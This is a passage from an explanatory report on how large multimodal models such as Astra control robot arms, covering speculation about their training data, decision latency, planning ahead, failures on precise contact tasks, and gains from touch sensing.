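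Astra may also have had a simulated body while it learned. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, and some of that training may have taken place in robot simulators. Even if none did, reinforcement learning in software means that Astra was not a purely passive learner.

Private robot recordings probably don't fully explain the models' ability to control robots. Models from three companies can now do this, and they work with robots, cameras and harnesses that outside laboratories put together. Upside-down camera images are also probably uncommon in robot recordings. All three models may still have been trained on some robot data, particularly since Google also develops specialised robot models.

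If Astra did learn from robot recordings, then like V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA it learned from the experience of other bodies. If it didn't, then text, images and work in software were enough for it to learn to pick up unfamiliar objects with an arm. Either way, unless it trained in simulators, Astra shows that a model can use a body competently on simple tasks without having had one during training. It is much weaker evidence about whether training a model this way is efficient overall, because nobody has trained a model with a body on a comparable amount of data.

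The next generation of models may be harder to interpret. In November, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had broken up its separate robotics team. According to *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026), OpenAI confirmed this but said it was not leaving robotics. Its robotics researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied teams moved to a department under Greg Brockman. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because there was so little robot data. This time it has moved its robotics researchers closer to the people who build its general models, so later models may well train on robot data from the start.

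### Slow decisions and difficult contact

A robot in the physical world can't always pause while a model reasons. In the RoboMME trials, Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds per decision, and the simulator stopped while it decided. In AMP1's successful trials on the physical arm, a task took 280 seconds on average, 211 of them spent reasoning. FLUX 3 Action needed 44 seconds when it succeeded, but it succeeded less than half as often as AMP1, and mostly on the easier tasks. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that in one test Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder.

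These figures are changing quickly. Jia and colleagues cut the average time needed to assemble eight parts from 37 minutes to under 8, and the cost from about $17 to $4, mainly by letting Astra send several commands at once and reuse measurements.

A slow model can also produce a fast movement if it plans the whole movement in advance. Jia and colleagues had Astra throw an object at a target, which requires opening the gripper at the right point in the swing, and it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. Zhang and colleagues had it write a program that played a simulated piano by sending new commands to two robot hands every twentieth of a second. Planning ahead works as long as nothing unexpected happens during the movement. Astra missed when the object was on a conveyor belt and kept moving while the model decided what to do.

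A program prepared in advance has a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues compared Astra with ASPIRE, a system that writes and refines a program and then runs it without further changes. ASPIRE's program built the pyramid in all 25 simulated trials, but in only 1 of 10 on the physical robot. Astra, which could look at the blocks again after each movement and change its plan, built it in all 10 physical trials. Even a model that learned most of what it knows elsewhere benefits from interaction during the task.

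Tasks with tight physical constraints remain difficult for these models. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tasks that are easy to understand but require precise alignment and combined moving and turning. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials. On a physical robot it reliably moved simple objects but succeeded in only 40% of trials overall. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their tests on physical robots because Astra's movements repeatedly damaged equipment. These failures look like gaps in physical understanding, but the JustRUA results show that poor information or an awkward interface can produce similar failures.

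Results conflict even on folding a towel. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Astra never managed it with any version of their system. In Jia and colleagues' tests, it folded a towel in all five trials when it could make the folds one after another, taking 51 minutes on average. Jia and colleagues gave it up to two hours, a depth camera on the wrist and the ability to write code, while Zeng and colleagues allowed it 100 decisions.

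Touch seems to help with contact, as Brooks's objection to learning from video would suggest. 数智前线 reports that a Tsinghua University team gave Astra a few demonstrations and turned signals from touch sensors in the gripper into images. On a set of simulated tasks, Astra's average success rate rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8% with touch added. For pulling out a key, it rose from 30% to 90%. When the key jammed, Astra used the pressure on each side to determine which way to move it. The team did not retrain the model to use the touch signals.
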